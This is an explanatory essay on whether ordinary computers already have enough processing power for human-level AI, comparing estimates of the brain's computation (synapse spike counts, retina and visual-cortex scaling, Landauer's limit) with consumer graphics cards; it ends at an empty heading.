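# Whether ordinary computers already have the raw power for human-level intelligence

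## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Human-level artificial intelligence means a computer system that can do the intellectual work a person can do. Forecasters have long asked how powerful a computer such a system would need. They tend to estimate how much computing the human brain does, because it is the only undisputed working example, and compare that with what machines can do. The mathematician John von Neumann made an early comparison in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). According to *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), he found neurons so much slower than vacuum tubes that only massive parallelism could explain what the brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later based forecasts on such figures. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s.

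Some writers think that computers already on sale are powerful enough for human-level intelligence. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, is enough to run an AI that thinks at human speed and does science as well as von Neumann did. His estimate applies about three years after the method for building such an AI has become widely known, when people have had time to make the program efficient.

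### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Some number of operations per second, F, is enough to do the brain's work.
2. Machines on sale perform at least F operations per second.
3. Whatever does the brain's work is human-level.
4. So the hardware on sale is enough for human-level intelligence, and something other than hardware is missing.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, made the fullest investigation of premise 1 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the human brain, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He assumed that a sufficiently powerful computer can in principle perform any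 cognitive task a brain can. The argument depends on this assumption, which most but not all scientists share.

Premise 3 is nearly a truism if "the brain's work" means turning certain inputs into certain outputs, which is how Carlsmith meant it. His examples include reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week as well as an average peer reviewer would. The definition excludes consciousness and moral status. It also excludes the body, so when a task needs hands, only the brain's part counts. The premise still needs a specified level of ability. Carlsmith had a generic human brain in mind and Byrnes had von Neumann's, and a system could plausibly match one without matching the other.

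The second half of the conclusion depends on an observation that is not in the premises, that nothing now running on such machines is human-level. It also needs a list of what else could be missing. The pseudonymous blogger lsusr (2021), in *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, listed four candidates: data, hardware, software too complicated for people to write, and missing theoretical insights. He ruled out hardware because more of it would not bring existing algorithms to human level. This argument is weaker than it looks, because extra hardware could be useless to today's algorithms and still be necessary for the right ones.

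### Operations, memory and training

F is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The figures are so large and rough that writers compare them by orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. Using this unit assumes only that enough of these operations can reproduce what neurons achieve, not that neurons do floating-point arithmetic.

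A standard floating-point number takes up 32 bits (binary digits) and a half-precision number takes up 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second, so the same graphics card has different ratings at different precisions. Byrnes put the RTX 4090 at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A comment on his essay put it as high as 10^15, though only for dense matrix multiplication, which is arithmetic on large, full grids of numbers. The choice of rating can therefore change a comparison with the brain by a factor of about ten, even if the estimate for the brain stays the same.

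A processor also needs data to work on. Memory capacity is the amount of data a machine can hold where its processor can read it quickly, and memory bandwidth is the amount it can move between memory and processor each second. The RTX 4090 moves about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so a program that has to read 10 gigabytes of data at every step can take at most about 100 steps a second on that card, however fast the arithmetic. At Byrnes's FLOP/s figure, the card has to perform about 80 operations for each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy all the time.

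Too little processing speed and too little memory have different effects. With a fifth of the necessary FLOP/s, a machine would think at roughly a fifth of human speed, which might still be useful. Byrnes gave an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC in 2033 will reach at least a fifth of human speed. If the program does not fit in memory, the machine has to keep fetching pieces of it from disk, which is far slower, and may be unable to run it in practice.

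Premises 1 and 2 are about inference, which means running a finished AI model. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of stored numbers, its parameters. Training sets these parameters by running the model many times and adjusting them based on the results. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games, as Carlsmith points out, while playing it once takes the computing for one game. The power to run a model is a rate, measured in FLOP/s, whereas training compute is a total, measured in FLOP. A machine that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and a slow machine can reach any total if it runs long enough.

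### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain has around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in signalling. Each neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When input from other cells pushes this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and charged atoms flow in. This produces a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, that travels down the axon, the neuron's long output fibre. The axon branches and ends at synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. At a synapse, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a thin gap and raise or lower the next cell's voltage. Neuroscientists summarise the size of this effect as the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn.

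A human brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The most common way to estimate F is to count the spikes that arrive at synapses each second and assign each one a number of FLOP. Half-precision arithmetic is more than exact enough, because most of the estimates Carlsmith collected for the information in a synapse's strength are about five bits or fewer.

### What counts as commodity hardware

Commodity hardware is a single machine that a person or small firm can buy at retail, such as a PC with one consumer graphics card. Data-centre accelerators are chips made for server halls, and many users rent them by the hour. Byrnes notes in a footnote that eight linked A100s, which are Nvidia accelerators, rented for under $10 an hour. That is cheap, but the rental company can see the customer's account and close it. This matters because much of Byrnes's interest in the question comes from whether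 anyone could monitor or regulate who runs a human-level AI. Supercomputers are even further from commodity hardware. Carlsmith used an accelerator, the V100 (about $10,000 and up to 10^14 FLOP/s), and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (about $1 billion and 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s) for comparison, so his statement that current computers cover the estimates he finds most plausible does not refer to PCs.

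In the discussion of *Brain efficiency: much more than you wanted to know*, Jacob Cannell held that about 1,000 graphics processors could run about 1,000 instances of one shared brain-sized network, if people knew the algorithms. That averages one processor per mind, but it does not mean one processor could run one mind by itself, since the shared network still has to be stored somewhere.

Other writers include cost in the definition. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines human-level hardware as hardware that matches the brain's computations per second at no greater cost than running a brain. After a 2020 update, it put the chance that such hardware already existed at 30%. Forecast dates can depend heavily on the class of machine. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's forecasts of when a brain could be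 simulated down to its chemistry for $1 million, which are 2044 at the earliest on their supercomputer trend and 2087 on their commodity trend.

### How many bricks are enough

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what we can learn about F from the brain. Someone wants to build a bridge across a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If it is made of brick, they can count its bricks, and if there are 100,000, then 100,000 is enough. Fewer might also be enough, because the old bridge may be a wasteful design. If the old bridge is steel, the builder must first work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel. How many bricks the bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer until someone says what the equivalence is for.

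A sound estimate of F gives an amount of computing power that would suffice, but the true minimum may be much lower. Premise 2 therefore holds if a PC exceeds F, but a PC that falls short by a factor of ten might still be able to do the work, since a program unlike the brain might need less. A possible exception comes from Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy. He expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. For such tasks, F would be near the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

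A computer also needs enough memory and bandwidth to make use of its processing speed. Carlsmith assumed that these and all other resources are adequate to keep all the FLOP/s busy, without significant overheads. He said explicitly that his figures therefore do not show which actual computers could match a person. This is a large assumption, because the estimated cost of matching the brain varies widely with the resource measured. At 2015 to 2017 prices, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) put brain-equivalent hardware at $300 to $3,000 when measured by storage, and at $200 million to $7 billion when measured by the speed of following connections through a large network, which tests communication. Premise 2 should therefore say that the machine must supply F operations per second together with the memory and bandwidth to use them.

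### Three readings of "the hardware is enough"

Even with all its premises granted, the conclusion can mean any of these:

- (a) Some program, perhaps one that nobody will ever find, would be human-level on this machine.
- (b) A program that people already have is human-level on this machine.
- (c) People could create such a program on this machine.

The premises support only (a). Evidence for it comes from estimates of how much computing the brain does and measurements of how much machines can do. The failure of existing programs hardly counts against it, since the right program may not have been written yet. To refute it, someone would have to show that a task people perform requires more computing than these machines have, and such lower bounds are hard to establish. Byrnes reports a case where one may exist. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligence could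 probably fit human-equivalent intelligence onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. A critic replied that processing live images takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which exceeds the chip's speed. Byrnes added that the 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspected was too little to hold what a person knows.

Claim (b) can be tested by running a published model on the machine and comparing its performance with people's, either through conversation, as Alan Turing proposed in 1950, or by some other test. Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s are irrelevant to this comparison. A negative result applies only to the models tested, so the claim has to be tested again when better ones appear.

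The relevant evidence for (c) is how much compute and data it takes to train a capable model, and how many failed attempts come first. Byrnes found that estimates of the ratio of training compute to running compute differ by about seven orders of magnitude, depending on whether they extrapolate from language models or reason from human upbringing. Either (b) or (c) would imply (a), but (b) and (c) are independent of each other. For example, a model that a company trained in a data centre and that runs well on a home PC supports (b) without making (c) more likely.

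Byrnes's claim falls between these readings. He supposes that people will find the program, by any means and on any machines, and will then have time to make it efficient. His claim is therefore about human ingenuity as much as about brains. This may partly explain why he disagreed with 108 forecasters on the site Metaculus, whose median estimate was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-parity system five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thought that was too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude. He guessed that the forecasters were assuming no important improvements in algorithms. He also noted that their test set a much lower bar than matching von Neumann, and that a very large and inefficient model might pass it.

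If only the software is missing, the remaining work could therefore be easy or hard. Grace described two possibilities for when hardware catches up with the brain. In one, the brain relies on easy algorithmic ideas, and human-level AI follows almost as soon as somebody with enough hardware tries. In the other, having enough hardware to simulate a brain is "basically irrelevant" because the program is the hard part. Claim (a) is compatible with both.

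## How much computing the brain does

Most estimates of F come from two methods. The mechanistic method counts spikes and other signals in the brain and assigns each a number of FLOP. The functional method takes the FLOP used by a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scales that number up to the whole brain. Carlsmith (2020) tried both in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the full report behind the summary described above, and put more weight on the mechanistic method.

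Simulating a brain down to its chemistry would take an enormous amount of computing, so a mechanistic estimate depends on which details the estimator leaves out. Carlsmith keeps only the signals that pass between cells. He reasons that a process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends. If a model neuron responds to the same inputs with the same signals as the real one, the chemistry in between makes no difference to the task. He then adds up the computing needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for every other kind of signal.

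### Counting spikes at synapses

The calculation starts with the number of synapses and the average rate at which spikes arrive at each. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, by the best available count, and most estimates put the number of synapses per neuron at 1,000 to 10,000, for a total of roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Synapses are harder to count than neurons because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

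Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, and older estimates of F often use an average of around 100. Recordings from living animals mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie argued in 2003 that the average must be low because the brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. After each spike, the cell has to use a lot of energy to pump charged atoms back across its membrane. Lennie calculated an average of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. When he used figures that all tended to understate the energy needed for a spike, he still got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body.

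Recordings can easily overestimate how often neurons fire, because conventional methods tend to pick out the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, mainly because of the energy argument. This involves some extrapolation from the cortex, which holds only 10 to 20 billion of the brain's neurons, and some cells elsewhere, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, are active. An average of 10 spikes per second would raise the top of the final range by a factor of ten, but Lennie would have to be wrong by one to two orders of magnitude for the average to be that high.

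### The cost of one spike

In the simplest model, simulating a spike's arrival at a synapse takes one FLOP. A spike either happens or does not, so a program only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Artificial neural networks use two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition, because their units pass on graded values that must be multiplied by the connection's weight before they are added.

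Real synapses are more complicated than the simple model. When a spike arrives, a synapse releases its chemicals only some of the time, with an average probability that ranges from below 0.1 to above 0.9. The effect on the next cell also rises and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this rise and fall, and at least 11 more for the weight and for learning. Christiano thought the randomness would take little computing to imitate, since a program could draw from a simple probability distribution. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways. Carlsmith set his upper figure at 100 FLOP per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves some room for anything else the simple model omits.

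Multiplying the factors gives his range:

- Low end: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s.
- High end: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s.

The amount of computing assumed per spike accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude between these results. It is also the least well-supported factor, because it depends on a judgement about which details a model can omit, whereas people can at least try to measure the other two factors.

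The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations update synapses even when they are idle. A program that updates every synapse once a millisecond makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and each update takes at least one FLOP. Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks do not require the idle updates and regards them as an engineering problem. If he is wrong, his estimate could rise by a few orders of magnitude. Even if he is right, skipping them is hard in practice, because most current neural network software spends time multiplying by zeros.

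### Working out when a neuron fires

A program also has to work out when the receiving neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but simulations typically update each neuron 1,000 or more times a second whether or not it fires, while a synapse receives a spike about once a second or less. The number of neuron updates is therefore roughly the same as the number of spikes arriving at synapses, so the computing they require isn't negligible.

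The computing required then depends on how the neuron is modeled. The units in many AI systems use a function that passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Computing it takes about one FLOP, so updating 10^11 neurons 100 times per second takes about 10^13 FLOP/s. A simplified spiking model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for how a neuron's membrane channels open and close, takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith used 10^13 to 10^17 for this part too, although he suspects that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary. Adding two equal ranges at most doubles the total, which is too little to matter at this level of precision.

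His suspicion rests partly on how well simple models predict real neurons. In one experiment, a simple model's predictions of how cells in the retina would respond to a film had an 80% correlation with their actual responses. The cells' own responses to repeated showings correlated at only 85% to 90%. In the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, a circuit of about 30 neurons produces the rhythms that drive the muscles. Researchers simulated over 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different settings produced much the same rhythm. A program may therefore not need to copy each cell exactly.

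This evidence has gaps. In many of the tests, experimenters injected current straight into the body of a neuron in a dish, bypassing the branches where input normally arrives. A model may also score well and still miss what matters, which Carlsmith compares to predicting the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce one meaningful sentence. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of conditions. A shortage of computing does not seem to be the main obstacle, so this failure is better evidence of how little people understand neurons than of how much computing neurons do.

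A neuron receives most of its input through branches called dendrites. Groups of inputs on one branch can interact, and a branch can produce spikes of its own, so dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation this adds. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a model without dendrites adds up the inputs and applies one non-linear function, such as a threshold. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the function, this takes 1,010 FLOP. If the model instead splits the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, and combines the ten results at the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. A tree cannot have more such functions than it has inputs, so the total can grow by a factor of about 11 at most.

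That limit holds for a model that processes every input at every time-step. Carlsmith counts computation at synapses only when spikes arrive, which makes their share so small that dendrites could account for most of the total. If a program had to recompute 100 or 1,000 branch functions per neuron every millisecond, the total could rise 100-fold or 1,000-fold. He says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model firing.

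### Imitating one neuron with a deep network

Some evidence suggests that matching each neuron would take far more computation. In a 2020 preprint, David Beniaguev and colleagues fed random patterns of synaptic input into a detailed computer model of one type of cortical cell, the layer 5 pyramidal neuron. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage at the cell body and predicted individual spikes very accurately.

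They traced the difficulty to NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose effect depends on the cell's voltage and lasts unusually long. When they removed this effect from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the larger network needs. Its first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time-steps into 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiply-and-add operations per millisecond. The other six layers take 3.4 million. The total is about 10 million per millisecond, and since each operation is two FLOP, one neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of his own range. If each synapse receives one spike per second, the network uses about 16 million FLOP per arriving spike, compared with the 100 he had allowed.

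A program could avoid some of that computation. Most inputs are zero at any given millisecond, and skipping them would save nearly all the work of the first layer. But the remaining layers would still need more than a third of the original total, so this saving alone would leave the figure far above 10^17.

The more important reply is that a much smaller network might do the same job. Beniaguev and colleagues described their network's size as an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, and published their data so that others could look for something smaller. They also reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed cell model it imitated, so one large simplification had already worked. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) needed far less for a similar cell. Using realistic input patterns and one non-linear function for all the dendrites, they predicted the voltage of a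 different detailed pyramidal neuron model with over 90% accuracy.

It is also unclear whether a computer would have to reproduce every spike to the millisecond to do what the brain does. Predicting a system's behavior can take far more computation than the system itself can perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do everything a supercomputer can.

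On the other hand, the cell model is itself a simplification, so a real neuron could be harder to imitate, and the network does not learn as a neuron does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed, as a direct test, teaching a single living neuron a task that such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Christiano was very sceptical that it would work. Carlsmith treats the network result as suggestive but does not base his estimate on one line of work that was then unpublished.

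### Learning and other signals

F has to cover learning, but much of learning happens too slowly to add much to F. An adult brain gains at most hundreds of new neurons a day, and in adult mice only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Even if each of these changes took a great many FLOP, the total would be small compared with the computing needed for the 10^13 or more spikes that pass through synapses every second.

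Synaptic weights change more often, but the usual models of this take little computation. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on the activity of the cells on either side, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train AI models, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi (2016) gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not wipe out old ones. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this model takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a simple synapse. All of these fall within 1 to 100 FLOP per spike.

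Lennie's energy budget allows a rough check on how much computing learning adds. More than half of the energy in the cortex goes to ordinary signalling, including the upkeep that lets neurons fire, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computing were proportional to energy, counting learning as well as signalling would less than double the total. That assumption is doubtful, though, because a process can use very little energy and still take a lot of computing to simulate.

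Some experts expect learning to require more computing. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may adjust its membrane channels as well as its synapses, and there are many more channels than synapses. Carlsmith ranks learning among the largest uncertainties in his estimate, but he does not think ignorance about how the brain learns is a reason to expect learning to require a lot of computing.

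Brains also signal in ways that bypass ordinary synapses. Some of these signals clearly affect behaviour, but they would probably not add much to an estimate that already reaches 10^17 FLOP/s. Neuropeptides are large molecules that drift between cells and act on whole groups of them. They are slow and infrequent, and a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also take part in some computation. In zebrafish, certain glia accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions are failing and then trigger a change in behaviour. But there are only about as many glia as neurons, and one estimate puts a non-neuronal cell's energy use at 3% of a neuron's. Even if each glial cell required as much computation as a neuron, glia would less than double the total.

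Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly from one cell to another, are harder to leave out because they work continuously. If a program has to update them every millisecond, they would account for most of the computing unless they were about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith still expects them to add little, mainly because neuroscientists consider their role minor. That is weaker support than he has for leaving out the slow chemical signals.

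### Scaling up from one part of the brain

A functional estimate avoids these questions about mechanism by counting the calculations a program would need to do the same job. Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. He assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, and that a program would need about 100 calculations per fibre, ten times a second. That comes to 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second. He multiplied this by roughly 10^5 to cover the whole brain, which gave about 10^14 calculations per second.

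The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to different levels of light. Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells, and Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to model a whole retina. He is very unsure of the figure, because it depends on the size of the image and on how the networks would scale to a million cells. The networks may also be larger than necessary, as Beniaguev's may be.

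Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain means multiplying by between 10^3 and 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's calculation then gives anything from 10^12 to 10^15, and the estimates based on deep networks give 10^16 to 10^20. The retina is also an unusual sample, because it is more specialised than the rest of the brain, changes less with experience, and has to fit inside an eye.

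The visual cortex, which processes what the retina sends, may be more typical of the brain than the retina is. Deep networks can sort photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy, and their internal activity predicts activity in the visual cortex unusually well. One such network, EfficientNet-B2, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise around ten images a second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed.

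To get from there to a whole brain, Carlsmith needed two more numbers, both of which he calls "very made-up". The first is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes into this kind of recognition, since the region also contributes to movement, prediction and learning. The second is how much more computing the network would need to match a person, since it still makes mistakes that people do not. His middle case uses 1% for the first and a factor of 100 for the second. The visual cortex has about 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. With these values, 10^12 FLOP/s corresponds to between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, so the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. More extreme choices give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

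The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) made a similar comparison with image recognition, speech recognition and translation systems. He estimated that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's capacity by a factor of between 10 and 1,000, depending on the task, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain. Using several tasks is better than relying on one, but every comparison still needs a guess at how much of the brain the task occupies, and nobody can measure that well when the same region does many jobs at once. A program that does the visible part of a region's work may leave out the part that needs the most computing. These systems also don't show that the parts of the brain that plan or reason could be replaced with as little computing.

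### Why the estimates differ so much

Many published estimates use the same basic calculation, multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate, but with different inputs. Ralph Merkle (1989) multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. Robert Freitas (1996) assumed 10^13 synapses and the same firing rate, which gave 10^14 bits per second, and converted this to about 10^12 FLOP/s by packing the bits into 64-bit words. Bostrom (1998) assumed 100 spikes per second and five bits per spike, and got 10^17. Max Tegmark (2017) assumed one spike per second and got 10^15. As Carlsmith points out, if the basic approach is wrong, none of these figures is a good guide. Their rough agreement is therefore not independent confirmation, and Carlsmith's own mechanistic range uses the same approach.

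The highest estimates come from counting finer details of the brain. Kurzweil (2005) allowed 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions in the dendrites. Paul Thagard (2002) counted proteins as processors. In a 2018 video, the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brain's molecules in real time. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) studied whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain in software, and gave a separate estimate for each level of detail.

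| Estimate, per second | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 bits | von Neumann (1958) | Impulses handled by individual neurons, without counting synapses |
| 10^12 FLOP | Freitas | Spikes at synapses, as bits packed into 64-bit words |
| 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP | Carlsmith, mechanistic | Spikes at synapses, firing and learning, in simplified form |
| 10^14 calculations | Moravec | Edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled up |
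| 10^15 FLOP | Drexler | AI systems for vision, speech and translation, scaled up |
| 10^15 FLOP | Tegmark | Spikes at synapses, at one per second |
| 10^15 FLOP | Sandberg and Bostrom | Average behaviour of populations of neurons |
| 10^16 synapse operations | Merkle | Spikes at synapses, at 10 per second |
| 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP | Carlsmith, functional | Deep networks that imitate the retina, scaled up |
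| 10^17 operations | Bostrom | Spikes at synapses, at 100 per second and five bits each |
| 10^18 FLOP | Sandberg and Bostrom | A network of individual spiking neurons |
| 10^19 calculations | Kurzweil | Spikes at synapses, with 1,000 calculations each |
| 10^21 calculations | Thagard | Interactions between proteins |
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP | Carlsmith, from Beniaguev and colleagues | One seven-layer network for every neuron |
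| 10^25 FLOP | Sandberg and Bostrom | The metabolome, meaning the cells' small molecules |
| 4 × 10^29 FLOP | Markram | A molecular simulation in real time |
| 10^43 FLOP | Sandberg and Bostrom | The random behaviour of single molecules |

The highest and lowest figures in the table differ mostly because they are estimates of different things. Copying a brain molecule by molecule may well take 10^43 FLOP/s, but that figure is almost no guide to the computing needed to write code or review a paper, just as the computing needed to simulate every atom in a pocket calculator is little guide to the computing needed to add two numbers. The units also differ. Bits, synapse operations and FLOPs are not interchangeable, and several of the older sources do not explain how they convert between them.

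Experts still disagree about how much detail the tasks require. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, attendees put the necessary level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, though they were not a representative sample of neuroscientists. Carlsmith found that some experts tend to assume simple models are adequate until someone shows what they miss, while others assume all the biological detail matters until someone shows that it can be left out. Neither group has the evidence to convince the other, because for most of the brain nobody knows what task a given circuit performs, so nobody can check whether a simplified version still performs it.

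Better instruments might not quickly settle how much computing the brain does. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 6502, an early microprocessor that people designed and fully understand. They could record and alter anything in it. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information.

### What Carlsmith concluded

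Carlsmith judged 10^15 FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough, and put the probability that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. The Beniaguev network, scaled up to the whole brain, would need slightly more than 10^21. An upper limit based on the brain's energy supply also made him doubt the highest figures, though he did not consider that limit conclusive. Estimates based on the brain's communication capacity, which he had not vetted, range from 10^14 to 3 × 10^17.

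He found stronger reasons to go below his mechanistic range than above it. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so a model of every cell may be wasteful. Evolution was also limited to slow, unreliable parts that can grow inside a skull, and it could not start again with a better design. But he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary, which favours low figures throughout his work.

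Carlsmith acknowledges that he is not a neuroscientist, that he relied on conversations with more than 30 experts whose views he often could not verify, and that these experts were plausibly more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole. His probabilities are personal degrees of confidence, but they are more useful than a range alone because they show how uncertain premise 1 of the argument about PCs is. Byrnes puts an RTX 4090 at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is about eight times the bottom of the mechanistic range, one-twelfth of 10^15 FLOP/s, and 1/1,200 of the top of the range.

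*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) expresses the world's computing capacity in units of brains, using 10^16 FLOP/s as the brain's processing rate, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17. Sharma took the rate and the range from earlier literature, including Sandberg and Bostrom's report, and made no new measurement. He attributes the upper part of the range to dendrites and then to slower chemical and glial signals, which Carlsmith expected to add little. He also gives a synapse 4.7 distinguishable states, citing a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues, but that study reported 4.7 bits, or about 26 states. Because Sharma's range restates older estimates, it gives no reason to revise Carlsmith's conclusion in either direction.

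## Landauer's limit as a ceiling on the brain's computing

The mechanistic and functional estimates depend on judgements about which biological details matter. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy also tries to set an upper limit on F using the brain's energy supply and a result in physics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information always releases at least a certain amount of heat, now called Landauer's limit. Dividing the brain's power, about 20 watts, by this limit gives the largest number of bits the brain could erase each second. That number is also a ceiling on F if matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP per bit erased.

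Some physical limits on computation are too high to be useful for estimating the brain's computing power. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram laptop could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second, with a memory that would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Landauer's limit gives a much lower figure because the calculation uses a real brain's power consumption and temperature.

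### Why erasing a bit releases heat

The physicist Leo Szilard described a simple memory in 1929. A partition traps a single gas molecule in either the left or right half of a cylinder, and the molecule's position stores one bit. To erase the bit, a machine has to put the molecule in the left half regardless of where it started, so two possible states become one.

Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. It is the natural logarithm of that number, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k, which is 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Before the erasure, the memory could be in two states, so its entropy was k ln 2. Afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy is k ln 1, or zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory lost.

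The surroundings gain this entropy as heat. Adding an amount of entropy S to surroundings at temperature T takes at least T × S joules of heat, so erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or 2.97 × 10^-21 joules.

The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), said that Landauer's principle follows almost trivially from basic thermodynamics. A brain or computer can store only a finite amount of entropy in its own parts, so if it keeps running, it eventually has to push entropy out. The brain does this through the blood and the skull, so the limit should be calculated using their temperature, even when the air outside is colder.

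The formula assumes that both states of the memory are equally likely. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that the minimum is more generally kT multiplied by the drop in entropy. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten holds less than half a bit of entropy, so erasing it can take less than half as much energy. *Second Thoughts on the Second Law* (2018) gives the example of the first N digits of π in binary. They look random, but a short program generates them, so a computer can in principle clear nearly all of them without using the full amount of energy. Strictly, the limit therefore applies to the information lost, not the number of memory cells reset.

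### A test and a dispute

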